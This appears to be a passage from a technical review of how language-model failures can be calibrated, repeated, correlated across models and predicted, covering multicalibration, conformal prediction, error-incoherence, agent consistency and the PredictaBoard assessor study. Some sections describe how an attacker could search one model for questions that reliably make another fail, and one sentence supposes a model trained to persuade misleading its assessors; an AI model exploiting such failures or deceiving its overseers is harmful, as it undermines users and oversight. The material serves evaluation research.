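2. For each pair of a group and a score level, calculate the gap between the share of right answers and the score. Square the gap and multiply it by the pair's share of all cases.
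3. Add up these numbers over the score levels of each group. If no group's total exceeds a tolerance α, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the pair with the largest number and shift all its scores by the gap.
5. Round the scores again and return to step 2.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 cases are legal questions with a score of 0.8, and 24 of the 40 answers are right. The share of right answers is 0.6, so the gap is −0.2 and the pair's number is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. If no other pair has a larger number, the algorithm lowers these 40 scores to 0.6. Some of these questions may also belong to the Finnish group, and the change could have made that group's scores worse, so the algorithm checks every group again.

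The repairs eventually end, even though one can undo another, because each lowers the Brier score. In the example, the mean squared error on the 40 cases falls from 0.28 to 0.24. The drop of 0.04 is the square of the gap, as it is for every shift. As long as some group's total exceeds α, at least one of its roughly 1/α score levels must contribute about α² or more, so each repair lowers the overall Brier score by about that much. Rounding reverses only part of this reduction. The Brier score starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the number of repairs is limited. Detommaso and colleagues state the limit as fewer than 4/α² rounds, or 400 for a tolerance of 0.1, however many groups there are.

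The proof assumes that the algorithm uses the true gaps, but in practice it estimates them from the calibration set. A pair with only six cases may show a large gap by chance, and repairing that gap makes the scores worse on new inputs. Detommaso and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm in three ways. Their version pools all cases at or below a score level, or at or above it, so each repair uses more data. It refits the pooled scores with a two-parameter curve instead of shifting them by a constant, and it stops when the error on held-out data stops falling.

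Their guarantee covers prompts from the same distribution as the calibration set. They warn that it doesn't hold for prompts written to attack the model. It therefore applies when someone picks among ordinary legal questions, but not when they invent a strange new kind of legal question.

### Results for language models

Legal questions don't come labelled as legal, so researchers first have to create the groups. Detommaso and colleagues grouped prompts by clustering those with similar numerical representations and, separately, by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. They then tested scores for four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. They got the starting score by asking the model whether its answer was true.

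On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, the modified algorithm lowered the average Brier score from 0.305 to 0.225. Histogram binning, an ordinary calibration method that ignores groups, lowered it to 0.230. Groups mattered more for individual subjects. For law, the modified algorithm reduced the mean squared gap between score and accuracy from 0.126 to 0.009, while histogram binning reduced it to 0.048. This means a typical gap shrank from about 36 percentage points to 9 with the modified algorithm and to 22 with histogram binning. Another method without groups, which rescales all scores with a single curve, did nearly as well as the modified algorithm on law. The modified algorithm had the smallest error in 10 of 16 subjects, but histogram binning beat it in four subjects, including religion and political science.

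Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found a sharper contrast between the average and the worst group. They had two small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 public figures, and scored each factual claim. They grouped the people by attributes such as sex, singly and in pairs, which produced 77 overlapping groups. In one setting with Llama, ordinary calibration reduced the mean squared gap to 0.00022 over all claims, but it was 0.058 in the worst group. The typical gap was therefore about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in the worst group.

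Part of the 24 points may be chance, since the worst of 77 groups tends to look bad even when nothing is wrong. But chance cannot explain most of the gap, because a method that enforced multiaccuracy brought the worst group down to about 8 points when measured the same way. Overall error also fell slightly.

The models in both studies are now old. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) used three more recent ones: Qwen3-Coder-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote ten solutions to every problem in three programming benchmarks, which produced 171,420 programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests. The starting score was the average probability the model gave to the words and symbols it wrote, including its reasoning. The researchers grouped the programs by complexity, length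 and programming language.

They measured success by the Brier skill score, which compares a set of scores with a forecaster who gives every program the overall success rate. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than that forecaster and negative values are worse. They had usable results for eight combinations of model and benchmark, and their figures average out as follows:

| Method | Uses groups | Average skill score |
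|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No | −0.73 |
| Platt scaling (one curve for all scores) | No | 0.15 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.16 |
| Basic audit-and-correct algorithm | Yes | −0.30 |
| Modified algorithm of Detommaso and colleagues | Yes | 0.35 |
| Multiaccuracy by linear regression | Yes | 0.36 |
| Multiaccuracy by logistic regression | Yes | 0.15 |

The abstract gives gains of 1.03 over the raw scores and 0.37 over ordinary calibration. The modified algorithm's corresponding gains on these averages are 1.07 and about 0.2. Most of the improvement again comes from calibrating at all, though using groups more than doubles the skill that remains after ordinary calibration.

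The basic algorithm did worse than histogram binning in seven of the eight combinations. Campos and colleagues note that it tends to overfit. A loose tolerance may also have contributed. They used 20 score levels and a tolerance of 0.05, which applies to squared gaps, so a group that contains every input would pass with a typical gap of 22 points.

Programming language was the most useful grouping and complexity the least. For Rust programs by Qwen3-Coder on one benchmark, the typical gap was about 75 points for the raw scores, 50 after Platt scaling, and 19 with the modified algorithm. A Rust programmer who trusted scores calibrated over all languages would have been badly misled, and anyone who knew this could have picked Rust to find answers worse than their scores.

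All three studies score an answer that the model has already given, whereas an assessor has to make its estimate before the model answers, with less information.

### Measuring the error that remains

Researchers usually summarize multicalibration by the error in the worst group, as Liu and Wu did. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (ITCS 2026), Derhake, Devic and colleagues argue that a good measure should reflect how much the scores would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated, and that an evaluator should be able to estimate it from a finite sample. They show that two natural measures each fail one of these requirements.

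One example has three equally likely inputs. The chances of a right answer are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + a, where a is zero or a very small number. One group contains the first two inputs and the other contains the last two. Every input has a score of 0.5.

If a is zero, the average chance in each group is exactly 0.5, so the scores are perfectly multicalibrated. If a is slightly above zero, the second group's average is slightly above 0.5. The worst-group error is then tiny, because raising both scores in that group by a/2 would fix it. But that change would make the scores wrong for the first group, which shares the middle input. The only scores that now fit both groups are the true chances, which differ from the current scores by 0.3 on average. The worst-group error can therefore be tiny even when the scores need to change a lot.

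Nobody can reliably estimate the obvious alternative, the distance to the nearest multicalibrated scores, from a finite sample. In the example, this distance is 0 when a = 0 but jumps to 0.3 for any positive a, however small, and no finite sample can distinguish a = 0 from every tiny positive a.

Derhake and colleagues propose measuring the distance to scores that are calibrated on every group and every overlap between groups. The middle input is such an overlap, so each input now has to be calibrated separately, and the distance is about 0.3 whether or not a is zero. They prove that the new measure is the same as the earlier one with its jumps smoothed out, and that it never changes faster than the true chances do.

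Because the groups overlap, the measure can require a very large sample. Twenty yes-or-no attributes can divide the inputs into about a million pieces. With that many pieces, the formula above requires only about 22,000 cases per piece, but the evaluator has to find that many for every piece. Derhake and colleagues prove that in some cases the total sample must grow exponentially with the number of groups. They also give a method whose sample size stays manageable when there are few pieces and none is very rare, but it gives only a range for the distance.

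### When a rule picks the cases that matter

Some models give a set of possible answers instead of a score. Suppose a medical model lists possible diagnoses for each patient, and its developer promises that the list will include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. This percentage is called coverage, and conformal prediction is a standard way to guarantee it.

The developer takes, say, 999 past patients with known diagnoses and scores how badly each true diagnosis fitted the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The threshold is the 900th smallest score, and a new patient's list contains every diagnosis that scores no higher. If the new patient is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 patients is equally likely, then the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The list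 therefore contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

Now suppose that the model has produced lists for 1,000 new patients, and 900 of the lists contain the true diagnosis. A clinic decides that patients with only one diagnosis on their list don't need a doctor's review. This rule picks 200 patients, and 60 of the 100 misses are among them:

| Patients | Lists with the truth | Coverage |
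|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| The 200 that the rule picks | 140 | 70% |
| The 800 that it leaves | 760 | 95% |

The developer's promise holds across all patients but not for the ones nobody reviews. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a real example from drug discovery. Researchers had prediction sets that were supposed to miss the true answer 1% of the time. When they looked only at compounds whose set contained the single answer "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong.

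Selection-conditional coverage is a guarantee that still holds among the cases a selection rule picked. To obtain it, Jin and Ren calibrate only on past cases that the same rule would have picked. For each selected patient, their method swaps that patient with each past patient in turn and reruns the rule. If the rule then picks the past patient, the method adds that patient to a reference set. It sets the threshold from this set alone. If the set contains 200 patients, the threshold is the 181st smallest of their misfit scores.

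The clinic's rule needs an extra step because it depends on the lengths of the lists, which depend on the past patients' diagnoses. After a swap, the new patient counts as a past patient and needs a diagnosis too, so the method repeats the swaps for each diagnosis the new patient might have.

The guarantee requires the new patient and the past ones to be exchangeable, given the other new patients. The rule may use past outcomes, but it must not depend on the order of the past patients. Someone also has to know the rule well enough to run it again, which excludes a doctor who picks patients by intuition. A strict rule leaves few past patients to calibrate on. With fewer than nine in the reference set, the basic method must list every possible diagnosis to guarantee 90% coverage.

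The repair makes the lists longer without making the model more accurate. If the clinic then skips the review only for patients whose repaired lists still contain just one diagnosis, it is applying a new rule that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Picking among methods causes the same problem as picking among patients. Suppose ten methods each reach 90% coverage, and someone always uses whichever gives the shortest list. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which one method, chosen at random for each patient, returns an empty list while the rest list everything. Each method is right 90% of the time, but the shortest list is always the empty one, so it is always wrong. Running all ten methods at 99% coverage would restore the 90% guarantee by the union bound. The paper shows that picking partly at random lowers the coverage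 each method needs. If no method ever has more than a 20% chance of being picked, which is twice an equal share, 95% coverage for each is enough.

### Two limits

A guarantee for each individual input would make selection rules irrelevant. Jin and Ren cite proofs that no method can give one with prediction intervals of finite length unless it makes assumptions about the data. Most prompts never occur twice, so a calibration set usually contains nothing about the prompt in question. Unless we assume that similar prompts have similar answers, the data are compatible with any answer to it. A method that must be right 90% of the time, whatever the answer is, must therefore include each possible answer at least 90% of the time.

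For the same reason, an evaluator who tests each input only once cannot tell a model like A from one like B if B's bad inputs follow no visible pattern. Derhake and colleagues suggest that collecting several results for each input may solve this problem.

A second limit is that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about what it is forecasting, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998. For example, a forecaster might announce a probability of failure each day, while an opponent who knows the forecaster's method decides whether the model fails. If the method is deterministic, the opponent can ruin the forecaster's calibration by making the model fail whenever the forecast is below 50% and succeed otherwise. Foster and Vohra's forecaster therefore chooses each forecast partly at random, and the opponent has to decide before seeing it. In the long run, whatever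 the opponent does, the model fails on close to 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%, and the same holds for every other forecast made often enough.

A proof by Sergiu Hart shows why this is possible. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, she could work out the true probability of failure each day, announce it and pass the test. She therefore has a successful reply to every strategy the opponent might use. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game of this kind, she also has a single randomised strategy that succeeds against all of them, so she doesn't need to know which one the opponent is using. The argument still works if the test checks a finite list of groups, because the true probabilities would pass on every group too.

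Good calibration is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster understands why a model fails. But the forecaster doesn't need that understanding to keep users from being misled. If the forecasts are accurate under every rule on the list, a person who picks inputs by one of those rules will find that the model fails at the forecast rate, and cannot make a steady profit by betting against the forecasts. A person who thinks of a rule outside the list may still be able to predict failures.

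## How far failures repeat across runs and across models

An evaluator can tell Model A from Model B by running every input twice. Only two or three of A's 1,000 inputs should fail both times, compared with all 50 of B's bad inputs. Choosing inputs can produce more failures than average only if the failure probability p(x) differs between inputs, as it does for B. Repeated runs show how much it differs, and comparisons between models show whether one model's bad inputs are also bad for another.

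### Variation between inputs and between runs

Let y be 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. If someone draws an input at random and runs it once, the variance of y has two parts:

Var(y) = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))],

where E means the average over inputs. The first part is the variation in failure probability between inputs. The second is the variation that remains when someone runs the same input again and again.

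With a failure rate of 5%, the total variance is always 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Model A's variance is all within inputs, because p(x) is the same for every input, while Model B's is all between inputs, because it either always or never fails on a given input. Model C falls in between, failing half the time on 100 of the 1,000 inputs and never on the other 900.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
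| Variance between inputs | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0225 |
| Variance within inputs | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Inputs expected to fail on both of two runs | 2.5 | 50 | 25 |

An evaluator can estimate the variance between inputs by subtracting the square of the failure rate from the share of inputs that fail twice. For Model C, this is 0.025 − 0.0025 = 0.0225.

This variance limits how much a chooser can raise the failure rate. By the covariance formula given earlier, a rule that picks a tenth of the inputs can raise it by at most three times the standard deviation of p(x). For Model C the standard deviation is 0.15, so the failure rate among the chosen inputs can be at most 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, and a rule that picks exactly the 100 bad inputs reaches that limit. The variance within inputs limits forecasters, because even an assessor that predicted every p(x) exactly could not have an expected Brier score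 below it.

### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors in a similar way for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran each question many times and divided the error into a squared bias, which comes from the model's average answer being wrong, and a variance, which comes from its answers differing between runs. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

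error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error, summed over all questions.

If a run can only be right or wrong, a question's error is p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is then 0.95 for Model A, 0 for Model B and 0.5 for Model C. Model A's value is below 1 because failing 5% of the time on every question counts as a small consistent bias.

Multiple-choice questions complicate this, because a model can be wrong in several ways. Suppose a question has four options and a model picks one of the three wrong ones at random on every run. It fails every time, so an attacker could rely on the failure. But if error is measured as the squared distance between the model's choice and the right one, a third of it counts as variance, because the wrong answer keeps changing. High error-incoherence therefore doesn't always mean that a model's failures are unpredictable.

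The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025. The tasks included MMLU, the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They also included the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where unit tests check the model's code. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times.

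For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts were three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before the question. Changing the examples changes the input, so some of what Hägele and colleagues count as variance would count as a difference between inputs under the definition of p(x). The programming and safety tasks don't have this problem.

**Length of reasoning.** Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length on all their main tasks. Accuracy also fell with length, so part of the pattern is that models reason longer about hard questions. They therefore also compared longer and shorter runs of the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate. A user who sees a model reason for unusually long has probably sent a hard question,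 but can infer little from the length of one run about whether that run went wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

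The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. But the models ran without random sampling, so the variance came from using 4,096 different starting points. The experiment therefore shows how errors vary across inputs, but not whether the same input fails differently from run to run.

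Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can rise while repeated mistakes become rarer. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, an older model always fails on 20 and fails half the time on another 20. Its successor always fails on 5 and fails half the time on 20. Expected failures halve from 30 to 15 and the variance stays the same, so error-incoherence doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. An attacker now has three quarters fewer inputs that fail every time, and no more that fail half the time. Judging how exploitable a model is therefore requires knowing the amount of error that repeats as well as its share.

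Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems doing complex tasks will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their evidence for this is limited because the tasks they tested had clear right answers and, in their view, well-matched training objectives. If a model is trained on the wrong objective, its consistent error may not shrink as it becomes more capable. The researchers acknowledge this and worry that such errors would come to dominate.

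### Agents that succeed once and fail the next time

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how often an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

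Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the score is 1 minus four times the variance within inputs. It would be 0.81 for Model A, 1 for Model B and 0.90 for Model C. Model A's failures are as random as they can be, but it still scores 0.81 because it fails only 5% of the time, and no model with that failure rate can score lower. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but accurate agents cannot score low on this one, so a comparison between agents should take accuracy into account.

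They estimated p from five runs per task. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. Using only five runs slightly inflates an erratic agent's score. If the agent succeeds at a task half the time, all five results will sometimes match by luck, so its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. According to the acknowledgements, an earlier preprint gave the calculation incorrectly, so figures from it should be checked against the later version.

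The study covered 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

All 15 models had low or modest outcome consistency, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

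The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that the model would choose the most probable next word every time. Results still varied, because rounding in parallel computations and server load can change which word is most probable. The setting was unavailable for reasoning models, which ran with their defaults. An operator therefore cannot count on being able to eliminate the randomness.

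The researchers also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Many models succeeded less often on the reworded tasks, and some were much more sensitive to rewording than others. A reworded request is a new input with its own p(x), so rephrasing may let a user escape a repeated failure or let an attacker cause one.

### When two models are wrong together

Companies often use a second model to check the first model's answers, or ask several models the same question. Both practices work best if the models fail on different inputs. If two models answer each input independently, the covariance of their failures equals Cov(p₁(x), p₂(x)), where p₁(x) and p₂(x) are their probabilities of failing on input x. It is positive if the second model tends to fail more often on inputs where the first does.

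*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used published results from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions).

On average, a pair of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and on 42.3% of such questions on Hugging Face. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on Helm, where each question has three wrong options, and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face, where questions have up to ten options. Agreement was above chance for 97.5% of pairs on Helm and all pairs on Hugging Face.

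In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same combinations by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, so the more one model overrated a combination, the more the other tended to as well. Some of this correlation may come from quirks in the human ratings, because both models' errors are calculated from the same human rating.

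Models from the same company agreed more often than other models, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where expected agreement rose from about 60% to 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

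The study doesn't establish why accurate models agree more when they are wrong. Two weak models that guess among three wrong options will agree a third of the time. Stronger models may agree more often because they can rule out absurd options and err mainly when one wrong option is tempting, so they tend to choose it. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will also seem to share an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right. They also cite work showing that different models represent text internally in similar ways, which could be another cause.

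### Better chance levels

A stricter chance level should account for tempting wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built one for 38 models on ten benchmarks. Each model answered each question five times, so two models produced up to 25 pairs of answers per question. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, the researchers calculated the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer.

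To find the level expected by chance, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 16% of pairs and at least one in 64%, a ratio of 0.25. If wrong answers from the other models coincide 60% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The researchers then scaled the excess:

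κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the expected agreement is 0.15, an observed agreement of 0.30 would give κ = 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. A κ of zero means no more agreement than expected. The calculation corrects for tempting answers but not for some questions being harder for every model. This is useful to someone choosing inputs, because those are the questions they want to find or avoid.

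On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, the researchers show four pairs of models chosen to cover the range. Their uncorrected agreement ranged from 0.021 to 0.465, so some pairs share far more failures than others. These figures cannot be compared directly with those of Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong.

The researchers could partly predict these pairs from unrelated text the models had written. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's answers helped a compression program shrink another's, after correcting for which characters the answers used. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, κ was 0.167 among the pairs whose writing was most alike by this measure and 0.086 among those least alike. After the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the relation held on every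 benchmark but was modest, with a rank correlation of about −0.22. Similarity of meaning alone did not predict κ, which was about 0.14 at both ends of that scale.

Models' shared errors in forecasting real events also need to be compared with a chance level. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors, averaged over the pairs of models, was 0.77, or 0.78 without questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

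Much of the 0.77 could arise even if the forecasts were unrelated, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve as "yes", and two forecasters pick numbers independent of the outcome and each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86. Spiro gives no chance level that accounts for this, and the comparison with humans is fair only if researchers calculated both figures the same way.

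The correlation does show how little averaging would help. If n forecasts have the same error variance v and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is

v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Averaging three models whose errors correlate at r = 0.77 removes about 15% of the variance, whatever the reason for the correlation, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. Averaging also does not remove a bias that the models share. All three gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points, so their average was about 11 points too high.

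### What voting can remove

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than it would be if their errors were independent, as a test on Colombian law shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the average was about 74.6%. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, which was better than most of the models but worse than the top four.

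The majority vote of the 15 models was wrong on 48 questions. If each model had been right 74.6% of the time, independently of the others, the vote would have been wrong on only about six, or about 2% of the questions. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. If they had been independent, all 15 would have been right on only about three.

Manrique and colleagues report that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They don't give the level expected by chance, which depends on how they counted. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models that guessed at random would average 67%.

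They also point out that on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, and infer that the group "knows" the answer but cannot recover it by voting. The figure is weak evidence that the group knows the answer, because 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7% of such questions. The result of one majority vote also doesn't rule out other ways of combining the answers, such as giving more weight to the better models. Identifying the better models would require questions with known answers, as would picking the best single model.

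Some of the shared failures came from faulty questions. Among the ten hardest, two referred to a document the models did not have, one depended on a court ruling issued after their training, and one had an answer option that gave one number in words and another in digits. Voting across models cannot correct for these faults, and adding more models will only make the wrong answer look better supported.

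Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected for independent runs, while the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging repeated runs is often impractical for agents, which cannot undo an action in the world and try again.

A majority vote over runs also makes the remaining failures more predictable. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails on a question. A majority vote over 15 runs then cuts a 30% failure rate to 5% but raises a 60% failure rate to 79%. Voting pushes each p(x) towards 0 or 1, so the system becomes more like Model B. Users see fewer failures on questions the model usually gets right, but an attacker who finds a question it usually gets wrong can more reliably make it fail.

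Choosing models for variety may give worse results than choosing them for accuracy. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank applicants. Firms hired the most suitable applicants when each used the latest model from one of five companies. These models agreed with one another more than models picked at random, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

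Agreement between the models could still harm applicants. In another simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If the rankings had been independent and random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview anywhere. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% had none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was necessarily a failure. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has less chance of an interview elsewhere than if the models' rankings were independent.

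### Using one model to find another's failures

Shared failures let a chooser search on one model and use the results on another. Suppose someone runs a set of questions on a model they control, marks the answers, and sends a second model only the questions that the first got wrong. The covariance formula then gives

second model's failure rate on the picks = average p₂ + Cov(p₁, p₂) / average p₁.

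If two models each fail on 20% of questions and their failures are independent, both fail on 4%, and the second model is no more likely to fail on questions the first model failed than on any others. If both fail on 10%, the second model fails on 0.10/0.20 = 50% of the questions the first model failed and 12.5% of those it got right. An attacker could therefore do most of the searching privately on the first model, and a user could set aside the riskier questions before paying the second model's provider for an answer. This applies to existing questions. Inputs that an attacker builds to defeat one model may carry over to others better or worse than existing questions do.

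Whoever runs the search must know which of the first model's answers are wrong. Without an answer key, they can only compare the two models' answers. If the models disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but if both give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't expose the error. The more failures two models share, the more useful one is for predicting the other's failures and the less useful it is for checking the other's answers.

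Kim and colleagues observed this problem when they used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This effect was often larger for models from the same company. The judge underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. An evaluator who relies on such a judge will underestimate the failure rate most on inputs where both models fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers.

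## Predicting errors before the model answers

An assessor estimates the probability that a model will fail on each input, based on the model's past successes and failures. Without one, a pharmacist who keeps dosage questions away from a model is guessing where it will fail. Training an assessor requires an answer key for the past questions, but it can then make predictions for new questions without one.

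### Building an assessor

Researchers usually build an assessor in four steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand questions with known answers and mark each result as a success or a failure.
2. Turn each question into a list of numbers. These can count short runs of words, or they can come from an embedding, a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
3. Train a classifier on most of the questions to estimate the chance of success from the numbers.
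4. Test the classifier on the remaining questions, and then on questions from a different source.

The different source matters because an assessor can do well on familiar questions for reasons that don't apply to other questions. If most of the hard questions in the training set are about law, the assessor may learn to predict failure whenever the word "plaintiff" appears, which won't help it predict failures on chemistry questions.

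A cut-off, such as "send only inputs with a forecast above 0.8", turns an assessor into a selection rule, so whether failures are unpredictable again depends on which assessors are allowed. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, define a model's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any assessor in a stated family F can reach. With the Brier score as the measure of error, this is

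unpredictability = min E[(a(x) − v)²], over all assessors a in F,

where a(x) is the forecast for input x, and v is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The family F is limited by what the assessors may know and how much they may compute. One assessor's poor result therefore sets only an upper limit on unpredictability.

Variation between runs limits AUROC as well as the Brier score. If a model fails 30% of the time on half of its inputs and 10% of the time on the other half, an assessor that predicted both probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of only about 0.66. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the assessor is poor or that the failures are close to random.

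### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to compare assessors on the same questions and models. It contains results for 41 language models, including 38 open models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its main question set is 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. The team trained 12 assessors for each model by combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three classifiers, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs.

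An assessor in PredictaBoard may not use the model's answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude answers because a model trained to persuade people might also mislead an assessor that uses them, and because producing an answer that will predictably be wrong is wasteful. An assessor may use the model's internal activity while the model processes the question, but the 12 baseline assessors used only the question's text.

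Most of the 492 pairs did about as well as guessing, and some did slightly worse. Only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. On a measure similar to the Brier skill score, where a constant forecast of the model's average accuracy scores 0, the best reached about 0.15. None of the four text representations was consistently best. The researchers also trained small language models as assessors, but these did worse than the simpler classifiers.

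Pacchiardi and colleagues use an accuracy-rejection curve to measure how many questions users can safely send, which an AUROC doesn't measure. They reject the questions with the lowest forecasts, measure the model's accuracy on the rest, and repeat this with higher and higher cut-offs. The "predictably valid region" for a required level of accuracy is the share of questions left when the model first reaches that level.

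For example, suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, which is about the accuracy of the best model in the study. An assessor sorts the questions into three groups:

| Forecast chance of success | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 |
| 70% | 400 | 280 |
| 55% | 200 | 110 |

This assessor is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.69, close to the best in PredictaBoard. A user who needs 80% accuracy rejects the bottom group and keeps 800 questions, of which the model gets 640 right. A user who needs 90% has to reject the middle group as well and keeps only 400. No cut-off gives 95% accuracy. If the assessor had predicted every result correctly, the user could have kept 833 questions at 90% accuracy and 789 at 95%.

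The real assessors showed a similar drop. The best pairs had large valid regions at 80% accuracy, which is unsurprising when the model already gets 75% right. They shrank drastically at 90%, and above 95% they were close to zero for every assessor. The best pairs at one level were not always the best at another, so a user should set the required accuracy before choosing an assessor.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then tested the same assessors, without retraining, on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The valid regions were smaller, and calibration worsened most. The pairs that did best on MMLU-Pro did not do best here, so success on familiar questions poorly predicted which assessor would work well on new ones.

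Weak models were also harder to predict than strong ones. No assessor beat the constant forecast for models with low accuracy, and richer representations of the text made the forecasts worse. The researchers suggest that these models may be inherently hard to predict. That would make sense if weak models often guess among ten options, because their failures would then resemble Model A's.

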